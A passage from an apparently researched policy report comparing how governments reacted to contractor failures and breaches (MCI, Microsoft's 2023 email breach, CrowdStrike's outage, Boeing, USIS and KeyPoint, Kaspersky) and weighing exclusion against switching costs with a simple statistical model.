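GSA still depended on MCI two years later. In January 2006 it planned to extend its contracts with MCI and Sprint, the other FTS2001 supplier, for two more years without competition, because the replacement contracts were not ready and agencies might otherwise have lost service, according to Route Fifty's *GSA extends FTS contract with Sprint Nextel, MCI* (2006). The same month, Verizon, which had lobbied hard for the ban on MCI, bought the company.

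### Microsoft's email breach

MCI had lied to its investors, but its phone service worked. Microsoft kept its federal business after the service it was selling had failed.

On June 15, 2023, State Department security staff noticed unusual access to the department's email. A hacking group linked to China had been reading mail in Microsoft's cloud for at least a month. The group got into the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador in Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft disclosed the breach on July 11.

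When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft had meant the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the forged tokens open government and company accounts as well.

On April 2, 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of security failures at Microsoft. The company had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had no alarm for old keys still in use. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, and did not correct it for months after realizing that it had no evidence for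 it. When the report came out, Microsoft still did not know how they had gotten the key.

The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul, starting with its chief executive and directors. The board could only make recommendations, and no agency had the job of enforcing them.

Microsoft did make several changes after the hack. The State Department had detected the hackers only because it paid for a more expensive license with detailed activity logs. In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to give all customers more of these logs at no extra charge, and federal agencies began receiving them in February 2024. In November 2023, it started a company-wide security program, which it expanded after the board's report. Microsoft says it moved its signing keys into protected hardware that replaces them automatically and tied part of senior executives' pay to security.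 Brad Smith, its president, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

The government took no binding action over the Chinese breach, but it did over another that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. In that breach, Russian intelligence hackers read the email of Microsoft executives and some of the company's correspondence with federal agencies. CISA issued an emergency directive 74 days after the disclosure, on the day the board published its report. The directive ordered agencies to examine the stolen messages and change any exposed passwords, but it imposed no duties on Microsoft.

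Federal spending on Microsoft is hard to total because agencies buy most of its software through resellers, whose names appear on the contracts. The available evidence suggests that its federal business has grown. In 2024 the Pentagon considered moving its staff to Microsoft's most expensive license, a plan that Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt criticized because of the breaches. Microsoft also remained one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skill to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days. About six weeks later, GSA announced the company's OneGov agreement and estimated that it would save agencies $3.1 billion in the first year, which suggests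 that agencies had been spending many billions on Microsoft products.

The government's dependence on Microsoft is partly a result of earlier security incidents. The research firm Omdia estimated in 2021 that Microsoft had about 85% of the US public sector market for office software. After the SolarWinds breach, the White House asked technology companies to help improve federal security, and Microsoft offered agencies free upgrades to its more expensive security products. ProPublica reported in 2024 that former Microsoft salespeople had expected agencies to start paying for the upgrades later, because switching again would be costly and disruptive. Many agencies did start paying when the free period ended. Microsoft described the offer as a response to an urgent government request.

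### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon program watches computers for intruders. Like Kaspersky's antivirus, Falcon runs deep inside the operating system and receives frequent updates. On July 19, 2024, an error by CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed Windows computers. The company had sent out a data file that made Falcon check a twenty-first piece of information when only twenty were available, so Falcon tried to read memory it was not allowed to access.

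CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and the Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

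The CrowdStrike outage fit Birkland's criteria for a focusing event almost perfectly, since the harm was sudden and severe and everyone learned of it on the same morning. Yet CrowdStrike reported that it kept 97% of the recurring revenue from its existing customers in the quarter ending in October 2024, barely less than before. It kept some of these customers by giving them extra products and easier terms. Annual growth in its recurring revenue slowed from 32% in July 2024 to 23% the following January. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in the two weeks after the outage but had recovered by early 2025.

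The government's response was mild. CISA published repair advice and warned that criminals were posing as CrowdStrike support staff, but it issued no directive. A House subcommittee questioned one of the company's senior vice presidents in September, and he apologized. The Transportation Department investigated how Delta Air Lines, which had taken days longer than its rivals to recover, treated its passengers. In 2025 CrowdStrike announced that FedRAMP had cleared Falcon for the government's most sensitive unclassified data.

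Agencies kept CrowdStrike partly because switching would have meant replacing the program on every computer and going without a familiar defense in the meantime. The nature of the fault probably mattered as well. CrowdStrike explained it in detail within weeks, and began sending the type of file that caused it to small groups of computers first and letting customers delay those files, so buyers could reasonably think a repeat unlikely. The obvious alternative for many agencies was Microsoft's security software, and the review board had condemned Microsoft's security culture less than four months before the outage.

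### The argument over large vendors

Critics say these vendors are too big to punish. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined the records of the 43 largest contractors, which had received over 45% of federal contract dollars in fiscal 1999. Its report *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) argued that large companies have an unfair advantage in avoiding suspension and debarment. A small company that commits the same offense as a large one may go out of business.

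Critics also worry that a vendor whose customers can't leave has less reason to spend money on honesty or security. Microsoft's lag behind its competitors in protecting its keys fits this argument, though many other things could explain it. Large vendors can also seek protection from politicians. *Hacking corporate reputations*, a study of how companies respond to data breaches, finds that major government contractors raise their political contributions more than other companies do. MCI and its rivals lobbied Congress heavily in 2003, and a congressional aide told Witte that members' positions depended largely on which company had workers in their districts.

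Defenders of leniency reply that exclusion punishes the wrong people. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2003, MCI's side asked whom its opponents wanted to hurt, since the executives behind the fraud had already left. The company still had 55,000 employees, and the victims of the fraud now had a stake in its success. Exclusion can also worsen government services. *Antitrust Enforcement and Product Market Dynamics*, by Brogaard, Coviello and colleagues, examines federal purchasing after the Justice Department brought cases against contractors for anti-competitive conduct. Other companies gained work, but contract performance in the affected markets got worse, mainly in complex projects and among new entrants. Simple purchases suffered little. The finding supports keeping a dominant supplier of something complicated, like a telephone network or an email system, but not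 one that sells ordinary goods.

The reply is a convincing argument against sudden exclusion, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because a buyer has other ways to respond. GSA put MCI under three years of supervision, and the agencies that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied moved accused companies to contracts that were harder to cheat on. After the 2023 breach, the government left Microsoft to set and report on its own program. It could instead have made the company's contracts conditional on carrying out the review board's recommendations, with deadlines and outside checks.

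Dependence also protects a vendor only while officials care more about avoiding disruption than about their objections to the vendor. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026 even though Pentagon staff relied on the company's Claude models.

A government that wants more freedom to act has to reduce its dependence before an incident, when contracts come up for renewal. It can split the work between suppliers and require that data be easy to move between them. Both measures cost money even in years without an incident, and two suppliers may not be enough. FTS2001 had two from the start, and GSA still expected to pay at least $100 million to move MCI's customers. GSA's 2025 agreement with Microsoft favors savings over independence. It gives agencies discounts for up to three years, and a free year of Microsoft's AI assistant if they already have its most expensive license.

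## Who gains when a vendor is removed

When officials remove a vendor, its work usually goes to another company. In 2003 the Air Force took about $1 billion of rocket launches from Boeing and gave them to Lockheed Martin, its only rival. Lockheed kept its advantage for less than four years before it merged its launch business with Boeing's. In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran most federal background checks, dropped its largest contractor, USIS, after hackers got into the company's network. OPM found that hackers had also got into USIS's main successor.

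### Boeing's launch suspension

In the 1990s the Air Force helped Boeing and Lockheed pay for new rockets, the Delta IV and the Atlas V, to launch military satellites. In October 1998 it awarded the first 28 launches, 19 to Boeing and 9 to Lockheed. At the time, Boeing had about 25,000 pages of Lockheed's internal documents, which gave it a good view of Lockheed's costs and prices.

Deputy Attorney General Paul McNulty described the case to the Senate in 2006 (*Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty*). In June 1999 a Boeing employee reported that a colleague, William Erskine, had hired a Lockheed engineer, Kenneth Branch, in return for the documents. Boeing fired both men and told the Air Force and Lockheed that it had a few Lockheed papers, which looked unimportant. Little happened until November 2001, when Lockheed discovered during a lawsuit between the two companies that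 Boeing had more of them and told the Air Force and the Justice Department. Boeing produced two more boxes in April 2002 and disclosed ten boxes a year later, according to the timeline in Ray (2003), *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket*.

On June 10, 2003, Lockheed Martin (2003) announced a lawsuit over the documents. On July 24, the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts. It also moved seven launches from Boeing's existing contract to Lockheed (U.S. Air Force, *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*, 2003). It disqualified Boeing from three new launches and gave those to Lockheed too.

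| Launches awarded | Boeing | Lockheed | Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 24, 2003 | 19 | 7 | 73% |
| After the Air Force moved seven | 12 | 14 | 46% |
| With the three new launches | 12 | 17 | 41% |
| After a waiver in September 2003 | 13 | 17 | 43% |

The suspension accounts for only three of the ten launches Boeing lost. Suspended companies normally keep their existing contracts, so the suspension alone would have affected only the three new launches. Boeing lost the other seven because the Air Force also reopened a contract that was almost five years old.

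Part of Lockheed's gain may have been compensation. If the documents helped Boeing underbid it in 1998, some of the ten launches should have gone to Lockheed from the start. Boeing disputed this, and McNulty listed the question as unsettled. Lockheed had also lost two launches because it decided not to build a launch pad in California.

Boeing soon received a waiver because of that missing pad. On September 30, 2003, the Air Force bought a Boeing launch for a spy satellite that had to fly from California, because only Boeing could do it, according to the U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (2003). A month earlier, the Pentagon had extended Boeing's contract for launches of GPS satellites on an older rocket by $56.7 million (*Pentagon grants Boeing waiver for Delta 2 launch*, 2003). In August 2004, it waived the suspension again for four more GPS launches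 worth $54 million (Satellite Today, *Boeing Wins $54 Million USAF Launch Contract*, 2004).

The Air Force first thought Boeing might regain eligibility within 60 to 90 days. The suspension lasted more than 19 months, until March 4, 2005, and was the longest for any major defense contractor up to then. *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* (Jablonski, 2005) reports that Boeing agreed to outside checks on its reforms and repaid the Air Force $1.9 million for the agency's review.

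Lockheed had to share the next large order with Boeing. The Air Force had planned a competition for up to 20 launches in 2004, but GAO's *Defense Space Activities* (2004) warned that the Air Force might delay it until the sanctions ended. In 2005 the Air Force dropped the competition and decided to divide 23 launches roughly evenly between the two companies. It wanted two types of rocket so that a failure of one would not stop all launches, and it spread the orders because a company with few of them might have left the business.

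Moving the seven launches and supporting a second California pad cost the government $227 million, according to GAO. Part of that came from higher Lockheed prices that had little to do with Boeing's conduct. Both companies had bid low in 1998 because they expected many commercial customers, and by 2003 it was clear that those customers were not coming. In June 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and the one over its hiring of the Air Force buyer Darleen Druyun.

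### From two launch companies to one

On May 2, 2005, two months after the suspension ended, the companies announced that they would combine their government launch businesses in an equally owned joint venture, United Launch Alliance. Lockheed agreed to drop its lawsuit. The companies promised savings of $100 million to $150 million a year.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, found that the two companies were the only suppliers of medium and heavy launches to the government, and that a newcomer would need many years and more than a billion dollars to develop a rocket. Moiseyev (2006), writing for the staff in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, said that the deal would "unambiguously" create a monopoly and that the government would probably see little of the savings. The FTC still allowed the deal in October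 2006, with conditions to protect other satellite makers, because the Pentagon had concluded that more reliable launches were worth the loss of competition. The Air Force did not certify another company, SpaceX, for these launches until 2015.

The suspension probably delayed the merger that created the monopoly, rather than causing it, because Boeing could not discuss future launches with the Air Force while suspended. SpaceNews (2005) reported that officials in government and industry saw the even division of the 23 launches, a result of the weak commercial market, as the likely final push toward the merger, since it left the companies little to compete for. The case still shows that a buyer that needs two suppliers can achieve little by moving work between them, because the Air Force punished Boeing by strengthening Lockheed and then had to keep Boeing in business as well.

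### USIS and KeyPoint

USIS began as a branch of OPM and became a private company in 1996. Its investigators interviewed the neighbors, employers and friends of people who needed a security clearance. In fiscal 2010 OPM paid USIS $417 million, about 80% of what it paid its three main contractors for this work. In fiscal 2013 it paid USIS $320 million, or 63%, KeyPoint Government Solutions $138 million and CACI $46 million, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. USIS's share was already falling before the breach.

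In January 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS of sending OPM at least 665,000 background checks as complete without doing the required quality reviews. That was about 40% of its checks between 2008 and 2012. USIS had also done background checks on Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA secrets, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. OPM kept using the company despite this record.

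The breach, in which hackers exposed the files of about 25,000 Homeland Security employees, became public on August 6, 2014, and OPM ordered USIS to stop work the same day. On September 9, OPM told USIS that it would not use its remaining options on contracts that expired at the end of the month. In Government Executive's *OPM Terminates Controversial Background Check Contractor* (2014), a spokeswoman attributed the decision to "a careful and comprehensive review" and gave no specific reason. OPM did not need a reason to let the contracts lapse. USIS's parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015.

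OPM moved about 54,000 unfinished cases to federal staff and to KeyPoint and CACI. Many USIS investigators kept doing the same work for a different employer, according to the ClearanceJobs Blog. OPM's *Federal Investigative Services Program Overview* (2015) shows that nine months later both companies had hired more people but still lacked the capacity to reduce the backlog, and OPM was bringing back retired staff.

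Clearances also became much slower. In fiscal 2014 investigators took an average of 75 days on the fastest 90% of new top secret cases and 30 days on secret ones. When a new bureau took over in 2016, the times were 170 and 120 days, according to IAPP's *New security clearance bureau hires privacy company linked to OPM data breach*. The two sets of figures may not measure the same steps. The loss of USIS was probably one of several causes, since OPM was also introducing new investigation standards and repairing its own computer systems.

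### The successor's own breach

After the USIS breach, OPM asked KeyPoint to let government experts test its network. KeyPoint's chief executive told Congress that the testers found weaknesses but no malware (Hess (2015), in *OPM Data Breach*). In September 2014 another government team found sophisticated malware on two computers. By then KeyPoint was becoming the largest private company in the background-check business. In December, OPM warned 48,439 federal employees that hackers might have seen their data, according to Nextgov's *48,000 Federal Employees Potentially Affected by Second Background Check Hack* (2014). In 2015, Homeland Security began notifying up to 390,000 more people. Hess said that neither the government nor the company had found evidence that anyone removed sensitive personal data.

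A much larger theft came to light in June 2015. Hackers had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million from systems that OPM was responsible for. The agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, told the Senate that an intruder had used a login belonging to a KeyPoint employee. The dates don't support blaming the theft on OPM's decision to replace USIS with KeyPoint. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) puts the intruder's first use of the login on May 7, 2014, three months before OPM stopped USIS's work. Hess also pointed out that the login was for OPM's own systems.

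The theft shows how little OPM knew about where its risks lay. Intruders were in its background-check systems from June 2014 to January 2015, according to Homeland Security testimony reported by The National Law Review. So when OPM took work away from one hacked company and gave much of it to another, it kept the results on a network that hackers had already entered.

OPM's Office of the Inspector General did not audit KeyPoint's security until the spring of 2015, more than six months after the transfer. Its *Audit of the Information Systems General and Application Controls* (2015) found that the company had a security program but also basic gaps. KeyPoint had no formal procedure for responding to an intrusion, some former employees' accounts still worked, and several systems had flaws that hackers already knew how to exploit. OPM was also sending the company more sensitive data than it needed.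 KeyPoint had fixed some of the gaps by the time the audit came out.

OPM dropped USIS within weeks but gave KeyPoint a 90-day plan for improving its network. USIS's alleged fraud justifies some of the difference. Another reason is that OPM had just lost its largest contractor and would have struggled if it lost KeyPoint too. In September 2016, OPM awarded new contracts to KeyPoint, CACI and two companies new to the program, giving it four suppliers instead of the original three (OPM, 2016).

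### What decides how much work moves

The amount of work that changes hands depends on how much comes up for award while the vendor is excluded, how much of that the vendor keeps through waivers, and how much its rivals can take on. The first depends largely on contract length. USIS lost all its OPM work in 55 days because its options happened to expire that September. Some of MCI's contracts came up for renewal during its ban, but waivers let it keep them. Boeing had years of launches under contract, and it lost most of its work because the Air Force reopened that contract.

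Who gets a removed vendor's work, and on what terms, depends on how many qualified rivals it has. Lockheed received every launch that Boeing lost because no other company could fly them. KeyPoint and CACI had to share another removed vendor's work with each other and with federal staff. A buyer with several capable suppliers can also ask them to compete, as the Pentagon could when it gave work to other AI companies after excluding Anthropic in 2026.

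Rivals can gain only as much work as they have the capacity to take on, and that capacity depends on what the vendor supplies. Investigators can change employers in weeks, but the rural carriers that had to replace Huawei equipment were still rebuilding networks years later. Lockheed's California pad was not due to open until May 2005, almost two years after the Air Force gave it permission to build there. When rivals can't take on all the work, the buyer must either waive the ban or wait. The Air Force granted Boeing waivers, so its satellites had rockets and Boeing kept some business. OPM made no exceptions for USIS, and people waited longer for their clearances.

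The extra work can also make a successor less safe. A company that is hiring quickly has less time to train people and check its systems, and hackers gain more by breaking into it. There is no proof that this happened at KeyPoint, where the malware may predate the transfer. OPM could still have reduced the risk by testing its remaining contractors before it needed them.

### Why rivals publicize failures

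Rivals make useful informants because they know the industry and have a lot to gain. Without Lockheed, the Air Force might never have learned about most of the documents, since Boeing had disclosed only a few and called them unimportant. Lockheed gained ten launches from the case.

In July 2014 Homeland Security awarded a USIS subsidiary an office support contract worth about $210 million. FCi Federal, a small contractor, had bid $227 million for work that officials rated as equal. FCi protested the award to GAO, arguing that officials had ignored the fraud case against USIS. Lawmakers had already demanded records about the award, and FCi had never filed a protest in its 20 years, according to The Washington Times (2014).

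GAO's *FCi Federal, Inc* (2014) records that the contracting officer knew of the fraud allegations against USIS mainly from the press and had not read the Justice Department's complaint. She also seemed unsure whether she could reject a company that no agency had suspended. GAO upheld FCi's protest, and upheld another after the USIS subsidiary had changed owners and won the contract again. GAO found that the officer should have looked into the allegations, but didn't decide whether USIS had committed fraud. A rival can therefore use an unproven accusation to reopen an award if the accusation is specific and serious.

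This rule is reasonable, because busy officials may not check a winner's record unless someone makes them. It also gives companies a reason to collect damaging material about rivals and release it when a contract is at stake. USIS complained in September 2014 that other contractors were exploiting its troubles. Companies will tend to report failures specific to one competitor and stay quiet about weaknesses they share, so KeyPoint had little reason to draw attention to contractors' network security in general. A protest can also hurt the company that files it, if agencies punish successful protesters as Cornaggia and Cornaggia's results suggest.

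USIS said it had itself reported the hack to the government. It then lost its biggest customer, while KeyPoint, which learned of its malware from government experts, kept its contracts. The fraud case makes the comparison imperfect, but other contractors could conclude that reporting an intrusion gives competitors a chance to take their work.

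## Whether government reactions track real risk

OPM stopped USIS's work on the day the company's breach became public, but federal agencies kept Microsoft after hackers read a cabinet secretary's email. These cases suggest that a government's reaction depends little on how much harm an incident did. A buyer most needs to know how likely the vendor is to fail again and whether a replacement would be safer, and past harm is an imperfect guide to both.

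### The cases side by side

The table puts the harshest reactions first. Reaction times for Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE start at the first public step against them.

| Case | Known harm | Reaction time | Severity | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | No proven misuse | 103 days | Removal, then a national sales ban | One company | Since 2017 |
| Huawei and ZTE | No publicly proven misuse | 5 months, but almost 6 years to a full federal ban | Removal, then a block on new models | Named Chinese companies | Since 2018 |
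| USIS | 25,000 employees' files exposed | Same day | Loss of all OPM work | One company | Permanent |
| Boeing | Held a rival's bid documents | 44 days from Lockheed's lawsuit | Ten launches lost, no new contracts | Three units | 19 months |
| MCI | $11 billion of false accounting | 401 days | No new contracts, with waivers | One company | 160 days |
| SolarWinds | Nine agencies broken into | Same day | Product disconnected, later signed statements | All software vendors | Statements until January 2026 |
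| Salt Typhoon | At least nine carriers broken into | 111 days | Duty to secure networks | All carriers | 309 days |
| Ill Wind | Bribes for bid information | 156 days | Certifications and job limits | All contractors | Partly still in force |
| Microsoft (2023) | 60,000 State Department messages stolen | No binding act | None | – | – |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers crashed | No binding act | None | – | – |
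| Fujitsu | About 900 convictions | No binding act in 17 years | Voluntary pause in bidding | – | – |

The two harshest reactions fell on vendors with no publicly proven misuse, while three very damaging incidents led to no binding action against the vendor. Switching costs explain much of this, since Kaspersky and USIS were far easier to drop than Microsoft or Fujitsu. Foreign control also mattered, although governments were slow to remove Huawei's equipment where it was expensive to replace. Boeing is the main exception, because the Air Force moved launches away from it despite the great expense. The speed of a reaction depended mostly on the powers officials already had, which is why OPM and CISA could act on the same day.

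Eleven cases can't show how governments usually behave, especially since all are well known and most are American. The table leaves out the many breaches that got little attention and how agencies responded to them. Convictions, stolen messages and crashed computers can't be measured in a common unit, and a ban that prevents harm leaves none to record. Agencies look better in Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's larger sample of whistleblower lawsuits, where they waited until investigations ended before cutting contracts. Reactions may follow the evidence more closely without press attention.

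### Counting exploited flaws

The most useful public record of which flaws in vendors' products attackers have exploited is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which CISA started in November 2021. CISA adds a flaw after confirming that attackers have exploited it, and civilian agencies must then fix it by a deadline. *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*, an analysis by the network security company Aviatrix, counts 1,612 entries up to June 5, 2026. Microsoft had 377 of them, more than the next four vendors combined.

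Aviatrix warns that these counts largely reflect how widely people use a product. Dividing them by each company's revenue is a crude way to adjust for size.

| Vendor | Exploited flaws listed | Revenue, fiscal 2025 | Flaws per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 79 | $24 billion | 3.3 |
| Cisco | 90 | $57 billion | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 377 | $282 billion | 1.3 |
| Oracle | 43 | $57 billion | 0.7 |
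| Apple | 93 | $416 billion | 0.2 |

Revenue is a poor measure of use. Apple earns most of its money from phones, and many of Adobe's entries concern Flash Player, which it retired in 2020. Still, after adjusting for revenue, Microsoft no longer stands out. An agency that runs Windows everywhere still faces many attacks on it, which is a good reason to supervise Microsoft closely. Replacing Microsoft would make sense only if a rival that did the same job had a lower rate.

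The catalog is even less helpful on vendors the government has banned. The May 2025 copy of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has 1,351 entries, none for Kaspersky, Huawei or ZTE. It does include Acronis, which Homeland Security banned in 2026, and Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese camera makers that section 889 covers along with Huawei and ZTE.

A vendor can be missing from CISA's catalog of exploited flaws for reasons unrelated to safety. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, explains that a flaw must matter to federal civilian agencies and have a workable fix to be listed. Agencies had to stop using Kaspersky in 2018, so its flaws would rarely qualify. The second condition can favor vendors that agencies can't do without. According to Beardsley, in *KEVology*, CISA left out the Windows flaw behind the BlackLotus malware because it could not tell agencies to give up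 Windows. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* also finds that the catalog omits 94% of the flaws that show evidence of exploitation.

Counts of all published flaws, exploited or not, are even more misleading. Jericho and Kang (2021), in *Assessing the 'War on Tech'*, found 2,227 for Cisco over four years and 813 for Huawei, but only 11 for Nokia and 8 for Ericsson. Fujitsu had 24, but only three were in its own products, including one in a keyboard. These differences mostly reflect how much each company discloses. Jericho and Kang concluded that such data could not justify a ban by either the United States or China, and that a total ban on Huawei was overkill without concrete evidence of a backdoor. They are right about the data, but the American ban was a response to fears of deliberate misuse, which counts of accidental flaws don't measure.

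### Insurance claims

Insurers can adjust for market size more directly, because they know which products their customers use and which customers file claims. The American cyber insurer At-Bay compared VPNs, products that let staff connect to an office network from outside. Its *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) draws on more than 100,000 policy years of data from 2021 to early 2025. Businesses with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as businesses without a detected VPN. The ratio was 5.8 for SonicWall, 5.5 for Palo Alto Networks and 5.3 for Fortinet, according to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools*.

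A second insurer, Coalition, found that in 2023 businesses with a Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim, and those with Fortinet devices twice as likely. Both insurers found a high rate for Cisco but differed a good deal on Fortinet, partly because Coalition counted all claims and At-Bay counted ransomware. Companies that run their own VPN equipment may also differ from other companies in ways that attract attackers. At-Bay sells security services as well as insurance, so it has some stake in the result.

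The rankings can change quickly. In 2025 the criminal group Akira concentrated on SonicWall devices. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) puts SonicWall at 55% of the ransomware claims that began with remote access, and Fortinet at 17%. These shares aren't adjusted for market size, but they suggest that a vendor's risk depends partly on which product criminals choose that year, which is a weak basis for a ban lasting many years. Adam Tyra, At-Bay's chief information security officer for customers, told The Register that the riskier VPNs were not inherently insecure but needed more upkeep than most companies could manage. A buyer who neglects updates would carry much of the risk over to a new vendor.

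At-Bay's data also shows that for three years in a row, businesses using Google's email service made fewer email-related claims than those using Microsoft 365, although the Google customers' claim rate more than tripled in the last year. This is only modest evidence that Google's service is a safer alternative, because most email claims involve criminals tricking a business into sending money, whereas the 2023 hackers were foreign spies who had stolen a signing key.

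The US government usually deals with flaws of this kind one at a time. In January 2024, when attackers were exploiting Ivanti's VPN products, CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect them and allowed reconnection after a rebuild. Ivanti is far smaller than Cisco but has 34 entries in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, so strict treatment made sense. The government's reactions to individual flaws follow observed attacks fairly well, but there is a mismatch when officials decide whether to keep a vendor at all.

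### What bans have achieved

A ban should leave the buyer with fewer or less damaging incidents. The available studies measure whether people stopped using a product and what the disruption cost, but not whether anyone became safer.

The security ratings company Bitsight tracked which organizations' computers contacted Kaspersky's update servers before and after the 2024 ban on Kaspersky. Umbelino and Olcott's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* reports that the number of these organizations worldwide fell from nearly 22,000 in April 2024 to about 8,000 at the end of November. Only 58% of the American organizations had stopped, and 19 American government agencies were still connecting, though some of the traffic may have come from security researchers. Bitsight's earlier *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban* (2024) found that several federal agencies appeared to be using Kaspersky products in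 mid-2024, more than five years after Congress had banned them.

Use fell by 69% in Germany, where the government had only issued a warning. Umbelino and Olcott ask whether warnings might work better than bans, but the data don't show whether they do. Germany issued its warning in 2022 and the decline came two years later, around the time of the American ban, so German customers may have been reacting to that ban.

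The ban also created a new risk. In September 2024 Kaspersky replaced its program on many American customers' computers, without warning, with another antivirus program, UltraAV. This gave a company unfamiliar to those customers the same deep access that had worried the Commerce Department.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) measures the effects of Italy's sudden, temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two days and then recovered, while searches for VPNs and the use of tools that hide a user's location rose. The ban therefore had a small negative economic effect, but it probably did little to keep Italians away from ChatGPT. An order to government agencies should be harder to evade, because agencies have more control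 over their computers than a country has over its residents.

### How far one incident should change an estimate

Statistics offers a way to combine a vendor's record with a new incident. Suppose serious incidents happen at a steady average rate that the buyer doesn't know. The buyer can describe its belief about that rate with a gamma distribution, a curve set by two numbers, *a* and *b*. In effect, the buyer's earlier information is worth *a* incidents seen over *b* years, so its estimate is *a*/*b* incidents a year. If the buyer then sees *k* incidents in *t* more years, the new estimate is:

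(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

One incident should change a buyer's estimate more when the vendor's record is short, because the buyer had less reason to trust the old estimate. A vendor with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 has an estimated rate of 0.5 incidents a year. After one incident in one year, the estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.6. A vendor with a shorter record, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, also starts at 0.5, but the same incident raises its estimate to 1.5/2, or 0.75. For a vendor with a twenty-year record and the same starting estimate, the incident would raise it only to 0.52.

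A year without an incident also changes the estimate more when a vendor's record is short. After such a year, the first vendor's estimate falls to 0.4 and the second's to 0.25.

One kind of overreaction occurs when officials start from the failure and ignore the earlier record, treating every vendor as if its record were short. They would put the first vendor at 0.75 when the evidence supports 0.6.

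The formula has important weaknesses because it treats all incidents as equal and assumes that the underlying rate doesn't change. MCI replaced its leadership after its fraud, so its old record became a worse guide to its future conduct. An investigation can also reveal much more about a vendor than the incident itself does. The review board found that Microsoft had an inadequate security culture, which should raise a buyer's estimate by more than one extra breach would. A vendor may also have a clean record because it is bad at noticing intruders. The State Department discovered the 2023 breach, and Microsoft might have taken much longer to find it on its own.

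### When exclusion is worth its cost

A higher estimate doesn't by itself justify replacing the vendor, because the successor will have incidents too. On a simple calculation, exclusion pays when:

(old vendor's rate − successor's rate) × loss per incident × years > switching cost

If the current vendor has 0.6 incidents a year, its replacement would have 0.5, and each incident causes a loss of $200 million, the expected gain from switching over five years is 0.1 × $200 million × 5, or $100 million. The buyer should switch if switching costs less than that. For the vendor with the short record, at 0.75 incidents a year, the gain would be $250 million. An official who mistook the vendor with a rate of 0.6 for this one would therefore overstate the benefit of exclusion by $150 million.

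The inputs are invented, but the formula helps explain some real decisions. GSA thought that moving MCI's federal customers would cost $100 million to $200 million, so with these inputs exclusion would break even at best. If removing Kaspersky's software from agencies cost $1 million in all, a difference of one incident in a thousand years would have justified it. Removal from government computers was reasonable even without strong evidence against the company. The 2024 ban on private sales needed a stronger case because far more customers had to switch.

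Britain's removal of Huawei from its 5G networks is harder to justify in this way. *Huawei's ban in the UK* (2020), by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, cites the government's estimate that removal would cost up to £2 billion and adds that this is only part of the effect on operators. If switching suppliers prevented 0.1 incidents a year for ten years, or one incident in total, an average incident would have to cost more than £2 billion to justify the expense. An attack that shut down the phone network during a war could easily cost that much, but an ordinary theft of data probably would not.

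The severity of a reaction should therefore not follow past harm closely. A buyer can sensibly drop a vendor with a small risk if that is cheap, and keep a worse one if every alternative is expensive or no safer. This makes the pattern in the table look more rational. Exclusion is only one option, however, so this reasoning does not excuse the absence of any binding act against Microsoft or Fujitsu. For example, if outside supervision costing $10 million lowered a vendor's rate from 0.6 to 0.5, the buyer would gain a net $90 million without moving any data.

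The result depends heavily on the successor's rate, which buyers often know least about. At 0.6 the buyer gains nothing and has wasted the cost of switching, and at 0.4 the benefit doubles. A company that takes on a lot of new work at short notice, as KeyPoint did, may also become riskier as a result.

### Supermicro and Juniper

These calculations assume that the incident happened. On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, a California server maker. The chips supposedly gave the spies a way into computers at almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied on 17 unnamed sources. Supermicro's shares fell about 40% that day.

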